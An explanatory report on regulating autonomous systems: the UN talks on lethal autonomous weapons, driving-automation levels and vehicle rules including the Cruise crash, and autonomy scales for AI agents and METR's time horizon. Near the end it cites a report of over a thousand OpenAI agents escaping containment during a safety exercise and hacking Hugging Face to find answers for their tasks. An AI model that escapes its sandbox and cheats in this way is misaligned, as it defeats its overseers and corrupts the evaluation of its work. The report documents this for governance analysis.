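The chair presented a revised draft on 3 September and, according to that day's United Nations transcript, acknowledged that some states did not regard the terms as agreed language in international humanitarian law or share an interpretation of them. He kept the terms, with more explanation, because they mattered to many other states. He also changed a requirement that people understand a weapon's capabilities and effects to a requirement that they be able to understand them because, he said, understanding is difficult to ensure.

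In his reply that day, the US delegate said the text should state legal principles correctly and clearly mark anything that wasn't one. Russia called the draft a step in the right direction that needed more work.

The group's session was due to end on 4 September but ran into the early hours of the next morning. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version removed references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as to design and development and to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that weakened the text, but does not say which of them objected to which words.

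The ban on using weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit probably remains in some form. Human Rights Watch doesn't list it among the removals and reports that the text still restricts systems that cannot comply with the law. France later described the report as containing clear prohibitions. Neither account gives the wording, so it is uncertain whether the phrase "anticipated and limited" is still there. Even if it isn't, Additional Protocol I prohibits its parties from using a weapon whose effects they cannot limit as the protocol requires.

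The chair's summary suggests that the report requires a weaker form of predictability elsewhere. When he presented the report to diplomats preparing for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people *can* understand how forces use LAWS and what effects to expect in different circumstances. The December draft had asked states to use testing and training to ensure that people *do* understand these effects. A state could meet the new wording even if only a weapon's engineers, and not its operators, understood it.

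France listed other subjects the group had left for later: legal reviews of modified systems, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters, the technical features of tests, and accountability in practice. The United States also said the group had needed more time to agree on when and how states should review modifications. For now, each state decides for itself whether a retrained targeting model needs a new review. This is a serious gap for a rule on learned weapons because they are usually improved by retraining.

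The report created no binding rules. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the United Nations record that the elements neither created nor changed legal obligations. In its view, even the paragraphs with the word "must" only restated duties each state already had.

### A definition by capability

States agreed on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS). Paragraph 25 of the report, quoted in international lawyer Aurel Sari's EJIL: Talk! article *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes a LAWS as "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". The combination must be able to identify, select and lethally attack a target without a human operator intervening.

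Several states disliked the reference to lethality. Belgium, in the United Nations transcript of 1 September, warned that it could exclude cyber weapons and other weapons without an inherently lethal capability. Greece and Israel wanted the reference. The compromise depends on the word "capable". The chair recorded that the test is what a system can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. An autonomous missile that could kill a crew is therefore a LAWS even if its owner uses it only to destroy empty radar stations.

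The definition excludes a weapon when the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. In Norway's examples, a weapon is outside the definition if an operator picks out a particular convoy of tanks on a particular road, even without singling out each tank, but inside it if the operator sets the weapon to attack enemy vehicles wherever it finds them. Similarly, under the chair's final reading, a weapon that selects its own targets within a category remains a LAWS.

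States also argued over whether a human had to determine the moment or circumstances of the attack as well as the target. Israel thought the important question was who chose the target. China objected that a condition about timing would cover many weapons that aren't autonomous, because armies have used passively triggered weapons since the First World War and nobody knows in advance when one will go off. Singapore observed that weather and enemy action make it impossible to determine the exact circumstances of any attack, and suggested referring to the "anticipated" circumstances. If states had accepted that suggestion, whether a weapon counted as autonomous would have depended partly on a judgement about predictability.

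Sari has two main objections to the agreed definition. The first concerns the phrase "operating together", which replaced the earlier idea of functional integration. A weather station may send useful data to a missile battery, but the battery can fire without it, so the station is not functionally integrated with the weapon. It might still be "operating together" with the battery. The chair said the two phrases conveyed the same meaning, but Sari doubts this.

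The difference matters most for networks. One drone's camera may find a possible target, a distant computer may confirm it, and whichever launcher is nearest may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next. As Sari points out, it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination is the weapon. This also makes the weapon's predictability harder to establish. A network with twenty cameras, five recognition programs and ten launchers could form 1,000 combinations of one of each, and testing one may provide little information about another.

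Sari's second objection is that "capable" could extend the definition to equipment that only might contribute to an attack. If a sensor counts as part of a weapon because someone could connect it to one, a state might have to review it under Article 36. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but he finds it unclear whether the states intended it. A broad reading would at least give reviewers a reason to test the parts of a network that choose the target, which may be far from the explosive.

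Rules that apply only to autonomous weapons don't cover software that only recommends targets to a human. SIPRI (2025) compared autonomous weapons with these decision-support systems and found that the distinction can blur in practice. Autonomous weapons operate only when forces carry out a mission, while armies use decision-support software at several stages of targeting. A rule based on autonomy therefore doesn't cover a list of targets that a learned system drew up the day before a mission, as long as a person chooses from it.

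### The ICRC, the United States and Russia

The ICRC wants a treaty that goes further than the September text. The treaty would ban both weapons whose effects a user cannot predict and autonomous weapons that target people. In its August paper, the ICRC objects to the latter on legal as well as ethical grounds. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, and the ICRC finds it hard to envisage realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law.

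The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, warships and military radars, partly because the status of other targets is harder to predict. A weapon could recognise a person in uniform perfectly and still be wrong about whether that person is a lawful target, because a soldier can surrender in seconds. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may carry commuters in the afternoon. A tank is a military objective by its nature, so it is likely to still be one when the weapon arrives. An earlier version of the chair's text included the ICRC's restriction.

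US policy has no comparable bans. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (updated March 2026) confirms that it does not prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The main policy document is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense reissued in January 2023. Its definition of an autonomous weapon system covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in Sari 2026).

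The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Testers must show that a weapon functions as anticipated in realistic conditions, including against opponents who adapt to it. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits its commander intended must stop or request further instructions.

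The United States therefore already requires a form of predictability from its own weapons. The main differences from the ICRC's proposal are who decides whether a weapon is predictable enough and what happens if it isn't. Under the directive, US officials decide, and they can change the policy or waive parts of it. Congress requires the Secretary of Defense to notify it of changes to the directive within 30 days and of any waiver, and to report each year until 2029 on the LAWS that the country has approved and deployed, according to the Congressional Research Service.

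A dispute in February 2026 showed that a general policy settles little about a particular system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the department use them in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current frontier models were not reliable enough for that, though he accepted that such weapons might eventually be important for national defence. The department wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose, but said it did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement. Better models could in principle remove Amodei's objection, since it was about reliability, but he did not state an acceptable failure rate.

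Russia argues that IHL already applies fully to weapons with AI and that states should choose their own methods of human control. In September its delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions or bans, and suggested that LAWS could reduce the harm of war. The December draft also affirmed that IHL applies fully to LAWS, so that point is uncontroversial. The disagreement is over whether the existing rules are enough. They oblige a commander to foresee excessive harm, but they don't specify how much testing a weapon that uses machine learning needs before anyone can make that forecast. A state can therefore judge its own reviews adequate and consider itself compliant without showing anyone the evidence.

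### The Review Conference

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, blocked the mandate because the conference decides by consensus. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the campaign for a binding protocol, and Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

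The states instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide after the drafting whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward after more than ten years of discussion. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate for binding rules.

Under the new mandate, states can return to the language they dropped in September. The United States has proposed subgroups for particular legal and technical issues, which would be a good place to work out what evidence could show that a weapon's effects are foreseeable. Every participating party, including states that want no new restrictions, would still have to agree to any answer.

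## Rules for self-driving vehicles

Regulators first sorted self-driving vehicles by how much of the driving a human still does, and have since added rules about what a vehicle can be expected to do on the road. The weapons negotiators have two more years to work out what evidence could show that a machine's effects are foreseeable, but vehicle regulators couldn't wait that long because companies already run driverless taxis on public streets.

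### The six levels

Most vehicle rules borrow vocabulary from J3016, a document that the engineering standards body SAE International first issued in 2014. The 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, sorts driving features into six levels by how they divide the driving between the human and the system.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who takes over if the system can't continue | Where it works |
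|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | No set limits |
| 1 | Driver and system, one task each | Driver | Driver | Within set limits |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Within set limits |
| 3 | System | System | A person who must stay ready | Within set limits |
| 4 | System | System | System | Within set limits |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a typical driver could manage |

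A driver using a Level 2 feature on a motorway has to notice a fire engine parked in the lane ahead. A person using a Level 3 feature in a traffic jam can stop watching the road but must take the wheel when the car signals a handover. At Level 4 the person can sleep, because the car will pull over by itself if it can't handle a situation. Engineers call a system at Level 3 or above an automated driving system (ADS).

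The levels apply to individual features rather than whole cars. The same car may offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 2 highway assistant, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 parking, and its level at any moment depends on which feature is on. Engineers call the "set limits" the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the feature. A Level 3 feature driving in mixed traffic and rain has a far harder task than an airport shuttle on a fenced track, which has been a Level 4 system for decades.

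SAE International also holds that no set of tests can conclusively establish a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level, which describes what it intends the human and the system to do. Under the Level 3 definition, a user who has fallen asleep is still responsible for staying ready to take over. Details of the levels may soon change, since GlobalAutoRegs lists an item called "SAE J3016-2026" on the agenda for UN talks in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026.

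### What a level does in law

SAE International assigns only technical roles and leaves legislators to decide the legal consequences. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires a special permit to test or deploy a vehicle at Level 3, 4 or 5. A Level 2 car doesn't need one, because the person in the driver's seat is still the driver and has a driver's duties and usually the liability.

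Britain divides responsibility at about the same place without using the numbers. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised vehicle cannot be prosecuted for the way it drives itself. The company behind the system answers to the regulator instead. A 2018 act makes the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

A trigger based on levels has a weakness because the maker controls the level. Two companies could install identical software in identical cars, with one telling its customers to supervise and calling the feature Level 2, and the other intending the car to drive alone and calling it Level 4. Only the second company would need a California permit, although both cars would make the same mistakes. This difference in treatment makes sense if the first company's customers do supervise, but if they don't,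 the law exempts the car with the weaker safeguards.

### Koopman's case against the levels

Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who has worked on automated vehicle safety for decades, is probably the best-known critic of the levels. He argues that a car that does only the minimum to count as Level 2 or Level 3 is unlikely to be safe. For example, the definition of Level 2 doesn't require a maker to check that the driver is awake. A Level 3 car may have a plan for stopping if nobody answers its request for help, but the definition doesn't require one. *Defining Safe Level 2 & Level 3 Vehicles* (2021), on his blog, acknowledges that SAE International's J3016 isn't a safety standard and doesn't claim to be.

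He also objects that the levels take an engineer's view, while a driver wants to know what she has to do. In *A Driver-Centric User's Guide to Vehicle Automation Modes* (2021), he proposed sorting vehicles by the user's responsibilities instead. He argued in *We're Using the Wrong Tools to Educate Drivers About Vehicle Automation* (2021) that more public education about the levels won't help, because a scheme for the public has to be clear from a single picture.

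The criticism that matters most for lawmakers concerns Level 2 cars, which are partially automated and still need a driver's supervision. Koopman points out in *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety* that makers can have a strong incentive to blur the line between cars that need supervision and cars that don't, and drivers who believe their car doesn't need it stop paying attention. In his *Written Testimony of Dr. Philip Koopman* (2023) to a committee of the US Congress, he said that rules for automated vehicles should also cover partially automated features. He called these features a convenience that adds nothing to safety, and expected them to matter more economically than driverless cars for the next five to ten years.

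SAE International's defence of J3016 is mostly in the document's own text, which "imposes no requirements" and treats the level numbers as names rather than a ranking. On this account, Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2, and a feature is not unsafe just because it is Level 3 rather than Level 4. An anniversary report from SAE, *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), presents the levels as a common terminology that helped engineers learn from one another.

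This defence of the document works, and Koopman concedes most of it, but it doesn't help a legislator who has made Level 3 the point where scrutiny begins. The levels are defined by who is supposed to be watching, so they are useful for deciding whom to prosecute. They are a poor guide to which cars need inspecting, and some regulators no longer use them for that. Since September 2024, UN Regulation No. 171 has set requirements for Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it, including checks that the driver is paying attention.

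### The competent and careful driver

When a rule covers a vehicle, regulators usually judge its driving against that of a good human driver. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, was the first international regulation for a Level 3 feature. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, at first only up to 60 km/h and since January 2023 up to 130 km/h. The system must not cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision.

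The regulation's guidance includes a model of a competent and careful driver for working out which collisions are preventable. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full force, at which point the car decelerates at 0.774 g (about 7.6 metres per second, every second).

Suppose a car doing 40 km/h cuts in front of one doing 60 km/h. The gap closes at 5.6 metres per second. It shrinks by 6.4 metres before the model driver starts to brake, and by another 3.6 metres before the two speeds match, so the model driver avoids a crash if the gap is more than about 10 metres when the danger becomes visible. A system that crashes from a 12-metre gap has done worse than a competent and careful driver, whereas from an 8-metre gap the model driver would have crashed too.

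The weapons proposals give no comparable number for "a reasonable degree of certainty". The figure of 1.15 seconds is rather generous, since a computer can start braking much sooner. It works because a motorway is simple. The guidance applies the model to a car cutting in, a car swerving out to reveal an obstacle, and a car ahead braking hard. Nobody has an equivalent formula for a junction with a cyclist, a delivery van and a child who may be about to cross.

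British law has long used the phrase "careful and competent" for human drivers, and the government's research page *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* explains that it is the benchmark for judging their driving. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, had considered two other standards: a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and an overall record safer than the average driver's. The average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone, so a careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average one.

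*Automated vehicles* (2026), the UK government's consultation on the draft principles, explains why the government rejected a numerical target, such as a fixed percentage reduction in collisions compared with human drivers. British trials will be too small for some years to give statistically significant results. The police data on crashes by human drivers have gaps, and benchmarks vary between types of road. Most importantly, the minister has to decide before the cars are on the road, when their collision figures are not yet available.

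The government proposes to judge vehicles by their behaviour instead. Examiners would look at how a vehicle controls its speed and position, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, deals with other road users and adapts to conditions. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar approach for lane-keeping systems, which it would compare with a driver good enough to start training as a driving examiner.

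The consultation then assumes that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, a fleet of them will be as safe as those drivers. This assumption is weaker than it looks. An examiner can learn a lot about a human driver in 40 minutes because people see the world in much the same way, so driving examiners have never needed to check whether someone can recognise a person in a costume. A learned system might fail to do so even if it pulls out of every junction perfectly.

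### Scenarios, unknown hazards and safety cases

Engineers have written voluntary standards that specify what "foreseeable" means. ISO 34502, which the International Organization for Standardization published in 2022, describes how to test a vehicle against scenarios. Testers vary the surrounding traffic, conditions that can interfere with the vehicle's sensors, and conditions that can upset its handling, such as a gust of wind or an icy patch. They use data from real roads to decide how extreme a scenario can be while remaining reasonably foreseeable. Within that range, they ask whether a competent and careful driver could have prevented a crash.

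Foreseeability here applies to the traffic rather than the software. A regulator can agree that a van cutting in at 10 metres is foreseeable without knowing how a particular car will respond. The test shows how the car responds, but only in the scenarios on the list.

ISO 21448, also from 2022, covers hazards that occur even though nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed and still fail to pick out a white lorry against a bright sky. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers fix or avoid the known hazards. They search for unknown ones through analysis, varied testing and driving on real roads, until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Since nobody can list the hazards that are still unknown, developers have to infer how many remain from how often they still find new ones.

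UL 4600 covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The American standards organisation UL first published it in 2020, and Koopman wrote the initial draft. The standard requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence and examined by an independent assessor, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for a stated use. It sets no required number of test miles and no pass mark. It has long lists of things that the maker must address or justify leaving out. The maker must also choose measurements that would show, after launch, if part of the argument was wrong. For example, if the argument depends on the car detecting pedestrians at 60 metres, someone must keep checking that it does.

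A safety case can cover driving on city streets, which a formula for motorway braking can't. But two competent assessors may disagree about the same safety case, and a manufacturer can write one that is persuasive but flawed.

### The rules in December 2026

Regulators have moved towards the safety case. The table gives the trigger and the main requirement of each of the principal rules.

| Rule | Trigger | Main requirement | Status |
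|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | Level 3 lane keeping on motorways | No reasonably foreseeable and preventable collisions | In force |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | An ADS that does all the driving while active | At least the safety of a competent and careful driver, supported by a safety case | Open to objections until late January 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A feature meant to drive without human monitoring | Driving safely and legally | Safety principles in draft |
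| EU type approval | An ADS in a fully automated vehicle | No unreasonable safety risk in relevant scenarios | In force |
| Chinese national standard | Level 3 or 4, except parking systems | Safety assurance throughout the product's life, and three kinds of test | Takes effect on 1 July 2027 |
| California permits | Level 3, 4 or 5 on public roads | The maker certifies that it has tested the vehicle and found it safe | In force |

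The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, approved the new global rules in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules are set out in two parallel texts, each under a different treaty. Regulation No. 185 comes under a 1958 agreement, in which countries that apply a UN regulation recognise each other's vehicle approvals. It is not yet law. A notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gave the parties six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 comes under a 1998 agreement, whose parties, including the United States and China, decide how to bring it into their national rules.

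Neither text uses a calculation like the 10-metre one as its central test. According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on the maker's safety management, the safety case and monitoring after launch than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The comparison with a competent and careful driver remains as a "general concept". In May the UK proposed guidance under which each maker would explain how it applies the concept, either with a model driver or with a list of behaviours (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, 2026). Two makers could therefore claim to meet the same standard by different methods, and the approval authority would have to decide whether the methods are equally demanding. The talks in The Hague will return to this subject and to "end-to-end" systems, in which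 a single learned model turns camera images into driving.

In Britain, safety is part of the legal definition of a self-driving vehicle as well as a requirement for one. A vehicle passes the "self-driving test" only if its maker intends it to drive itself and it can do so safely and legally. A car that drives itself dangerously is not legally a self-driving car, so its user gets none of the legal protection. A maker therefore cannot gain the benefits of the label merely by announcing a level of automation. The consultation on the principles closed in September, and the government expects to put the final version before Parliament in 2027, as the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026) reports.

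The EU approves the driving systems of fully automated vehicles. According to the text on EUR-Lex, these systems are too complex to assess with performance tests alone, so makers must also document that each system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its life. An amendment, also on EUR-Lex, sets separate technical requirements for automated valet parking.

China uses the SAE-style levels directly. Its mandatory standard, according to China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026), requires simulation, field and road tests. A Level 3 vehicle must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over, which addresses one of the gaps Koopman found in the bare definition. At the UN, China's delegate said the national rules build on the UN draft but add more detailed provisions.

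The United States leaves most of this to makers and states. Federal law has no approval stage, so makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can order a recall later. Since 2021, NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving Level 2 systems or an ADS. NHTSA asked the public in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (January 2026) whether the UN draft conflicts with existing American standards and how it might affect innovation. The global text now exists, but the United States can decline to adopt it by giving written reasons.

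### Predictable to whom?

Almost all of these requirements concern what a regulator or a maker can foresee, whereas people outside the car need to anticipate its next move from what they can see. A maker may know that a certain model brakes hard for drifting litter about once every 10,000 kilometres, but the motorcyclist behind it sees only a car stopping for no apparent reason. Conversely, a car may drive so conventionally that everyone around it knows what it will do next, while its maker does not know how it will respond to a flooded underpass.

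The British draft has the clearest requirement that vehicles be predictable to other road users. Principle 5 requires self-driving vehicles to "behave in a predictable manner", which includes behaving in ways that other road users understand and signalling clearly. Respondents to an earlier government call for evidence had also named predictable driving as a mark of a careful and competent human driver. Regulation No. 157 has a narrower requirement that the car switch on its hazard lights if nobody takes over and it begins an emergency stop.

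The British government left explainability out of the principles, saying that other parts of the regulatory framework could handle it better. A pedestrian at a crossing needs to know that a car is slowing down but doesn't need to know the reason.

### The Cruise collision

A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 tested California's version of these rules. A car driven by a person hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but still hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

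Cruise held permits to operate without a driver, so it plainly met the trigger. To get its deployment permit, it had certified that it had tested its vehicles and was satisfied that they were safe. The vehicles also had to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition" (a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash) without human help. Pulling over is a standard way to do that and is SAE International's example. SAE also notes that the right response may depend on the relative risks of continuing, pulling off the road and stopping in place.

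The taxi handled the emergency by itself, as a Level 4 vehicle is supposed to do. But its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, for which Cruise had programmed it to clear the lane. It had also lost track of where the woman was. Engineers at the consultancy Exponent, whose analysis accompanied a report that Cruise commissioned, concluded that an attentive human would have realised there had been an impact and would not have driven on without checking.

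The competent-and-careful standard has to be applied separately to the first impact and the dragging. Another driver's crash caused the first impact, with very little warning. The dragging was easy to prevent by staying still, but it's harder to say whether it was foreseeable. Nobody at Cruise seems to have planned for this exact sequence. Still, it's easy to imagine a person trapped under a vehicle after a crash, and Cruise could well have identified the risk if it had considered in a safety case when pulling over is dangerous. Driving alone probably would not have revealed it, because Cruise later estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles, and its fleet had driven only about 5 million miles without a human driver.

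On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. Its main reasons were that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had not at first shown officials the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed this. The report it commissioned found that employees had tried to play the whole video, had trouble with their internet connection, and didn't mention the dragging aloud. Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver.

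In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would remain stopped after a similar crash. The federal penalties, which Cruise agreed to in 2024, were for its reporting of the crash: $1.5 million to NHTSA for reports that left out the dragging, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

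## Rules for AI agents

Vehicle regulators borrowed SAE International's J3016 scale, but lawmakers who want to grade AI agents have no single scale to use. Researchers have proposed several, following earlier work such as a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea vehicles, but the scales don't match. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), the user is a "consultant" at Level 3, whom the agent asks for advice. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares several scales, including one in which the AI is the consultant at Level 2 and does substantial work only when a human calls on it. A contract that allowed "consultant-level autonomy" could therefore refer to either level.

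### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues define an agent's autonomy as how much its developers designed it to operate without its user's involvement. They treat autonomy as a design decision, separate from the agent's capabilities, and grade an agent by the role it leaves to the user.

Suppose a school uses an agent to buy its supplies. The school changes only the agent's permissions, while the model, the supplier websites and the budget stay the same.

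| Level | User's role | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Search catalogues and suggest items when the office manager asks; only she can fill the basket or pay |
| 2 | Collaborator | Also fill a shared basket, which she can edit at any time; only she can pay |
| 3 | Consultant | Plan and place the month's orders, after showing her the plan and asking what she prefers |
| 4 | Approver | Order without consulting her, except that anything over £200 needs her approval |
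| 5 | Observer | Place any order within the budget; she can read the log and switch the agent off |

The school can move the agent from Level 4 to Level 5 by deleting one payment rule. This doesn't change the model's ability or error rate. If it misreads pack sizes in one order out of 200, and buys ten boxes of paper when the school wanted ten reams, it will do so equally often at every level. At Level 2 the manager has a chance to notice the mistake before she pays, but at Level 5 she may not find out until the paper is delivered.

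An agent's level is also a poor guide to how much damage it can do. If the school raises the approval limit from £200 to £20,000, the agent is still at Level 4. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) addresses this by defining autonomy separately from permission to act. In its scheme, an agent at level A1 can only analyse and propose, one at A2 acts after a human or an equivalent outside check confirms the action, and one at A3 acts alone within set limits. An agent at A4 can also pass some of its authority to other agents. The spending limit is a separate setting, and no level lets an agent act without limits.

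The five roles also don't guarantee human involvement when agents pass work to other agents. Feng and colleagues count an AI system as a user if it makes the initial request. A purchasing agent that needs approval from a second agent could therefore be at Level 4 with no human involved in its purchases. A legislator who borrowed the levels would have to add that the approver must be a person.

Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue "autonomy certificates", which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a given model, tools and environment. The developer would submit the agent and an "autonomy case", modelled on a safety case, arguing that the agent stays at or below that level. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate.

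The proposed test for an agent's level of autonomy measures capability, which the framework is supposed to keep separate from autonomy. Examiners first run the agent without help from a user. If it reaches a set success rate, it is at Level 5. If it fails, they add approvals, then advice, and so on until it succeeds, and the amount of help it needed determines its level. An incompetent agent that acts without asking anyone would fail the first run and receive a low level, so it would get the lightest scrutiny when it needs a lot.

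A grade based on an agent's permissions is also accurate only if the agent can't bypass them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. A certificate listing the permissions those agents officially had would not have described what they did.

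### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade agents on four properties. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, on a scale from 0 to 5 that they adapted from the driving levels. Efficacy is how much the agent can change its surroundings, weighted by how much those surroundings matter. Goal complexity rises as an agent has to split a goal into parts and balance them against each other. Generality is the range of different tasks the agent can do. They graded four systems, two of them now old:

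| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy grade. A rule that applied at autonomy level 3 and above would impose the same duties on a program that can only place stones on a board as on one that can operate a web browser. Their efficacy grades differ, which is a good argument for using at least two of the properties to decide when a rule applies.

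The efficacy grade is harder to apply to the agents companies now sell. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel distinguish simulated environments, "mediated" ones, where an agent affects the world only through people, and physical ones, where it moves objects. A purchasing agent fits none of these well, because it can pay a supplier real money without acting through a person or moving an object. For such an agent, whether somebody can undo the action probably matters more than the type of environment. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest reversibility as a possible addition.

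They also assume that less autonomous agents are more predictable, and suggest that agents with restricted autonomy may need only periodic review because their actions are "predictable and tightly constrained". A script that reorders toner on the first of the month fits that description, but a language model that does a single task under supervision may not. If it summarises patients' notes, for example, nobody may know which summaries will leave out an allergy. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts the five user roles and likewise requires stricter controls at higher levels. That is sensible, but a company also needs a reason to closely check a Level 1 agent whose mistakes are difficult to spot.

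### METR's time horizon

People often quote the time horizon, a metric from the AI evaluation research organisation METR, as if it measured how autonomous AI has become. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

METR pays skilled people to complete tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It runs an agent on each task, usually six times. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, with the agent's success rate falling as human completion time rises, and finds the completion time at which the curve crosses 50%.

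In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. The horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. METR needed harder tasks because its older set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

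A 27-hour time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can do, not how long it can work unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person would. The time horizon also doesn't determine whether the model may be left alone. The school's agent has the same time horizon at Level 1, where it can't buy anything, as at Level 5.

A 50% success rate would be far too low as a safety standard for most work, and METR doesn't propose it as one. In a January note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) warns that people can't necessarily delegate every task shorter than an AI's 50% time horizon. Some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time.

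A model's time horizon falls steeply as the required success rate rises. In the original work on time horizons, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that 80% horizons were about five times shorter than 50% horizons. At that ratio, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person a little over five hours. Nobody has shown that METR's curve holds at very high success rates, but if it does, the 99% horizon would be about 200 times shorter than the 50% horizon. The same model would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about eight minutes or less.

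METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it can't measure them. It estimates that it would need about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, no model could score above 98%, and every model would appear to have a 99% horizon of zero.

The average also doesn't show which tasks an agent will fail. METR gives the example of a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in each group could delegate a good deal to the agent, but the time horizon doesn't identify them. It also doesn't distinguish harmless failures from harmful ones, since an agent that stops and reports that it is stuck fails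 the task just as one that wipes the database does.

The figures are also imprecise. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. In the LessWrong post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

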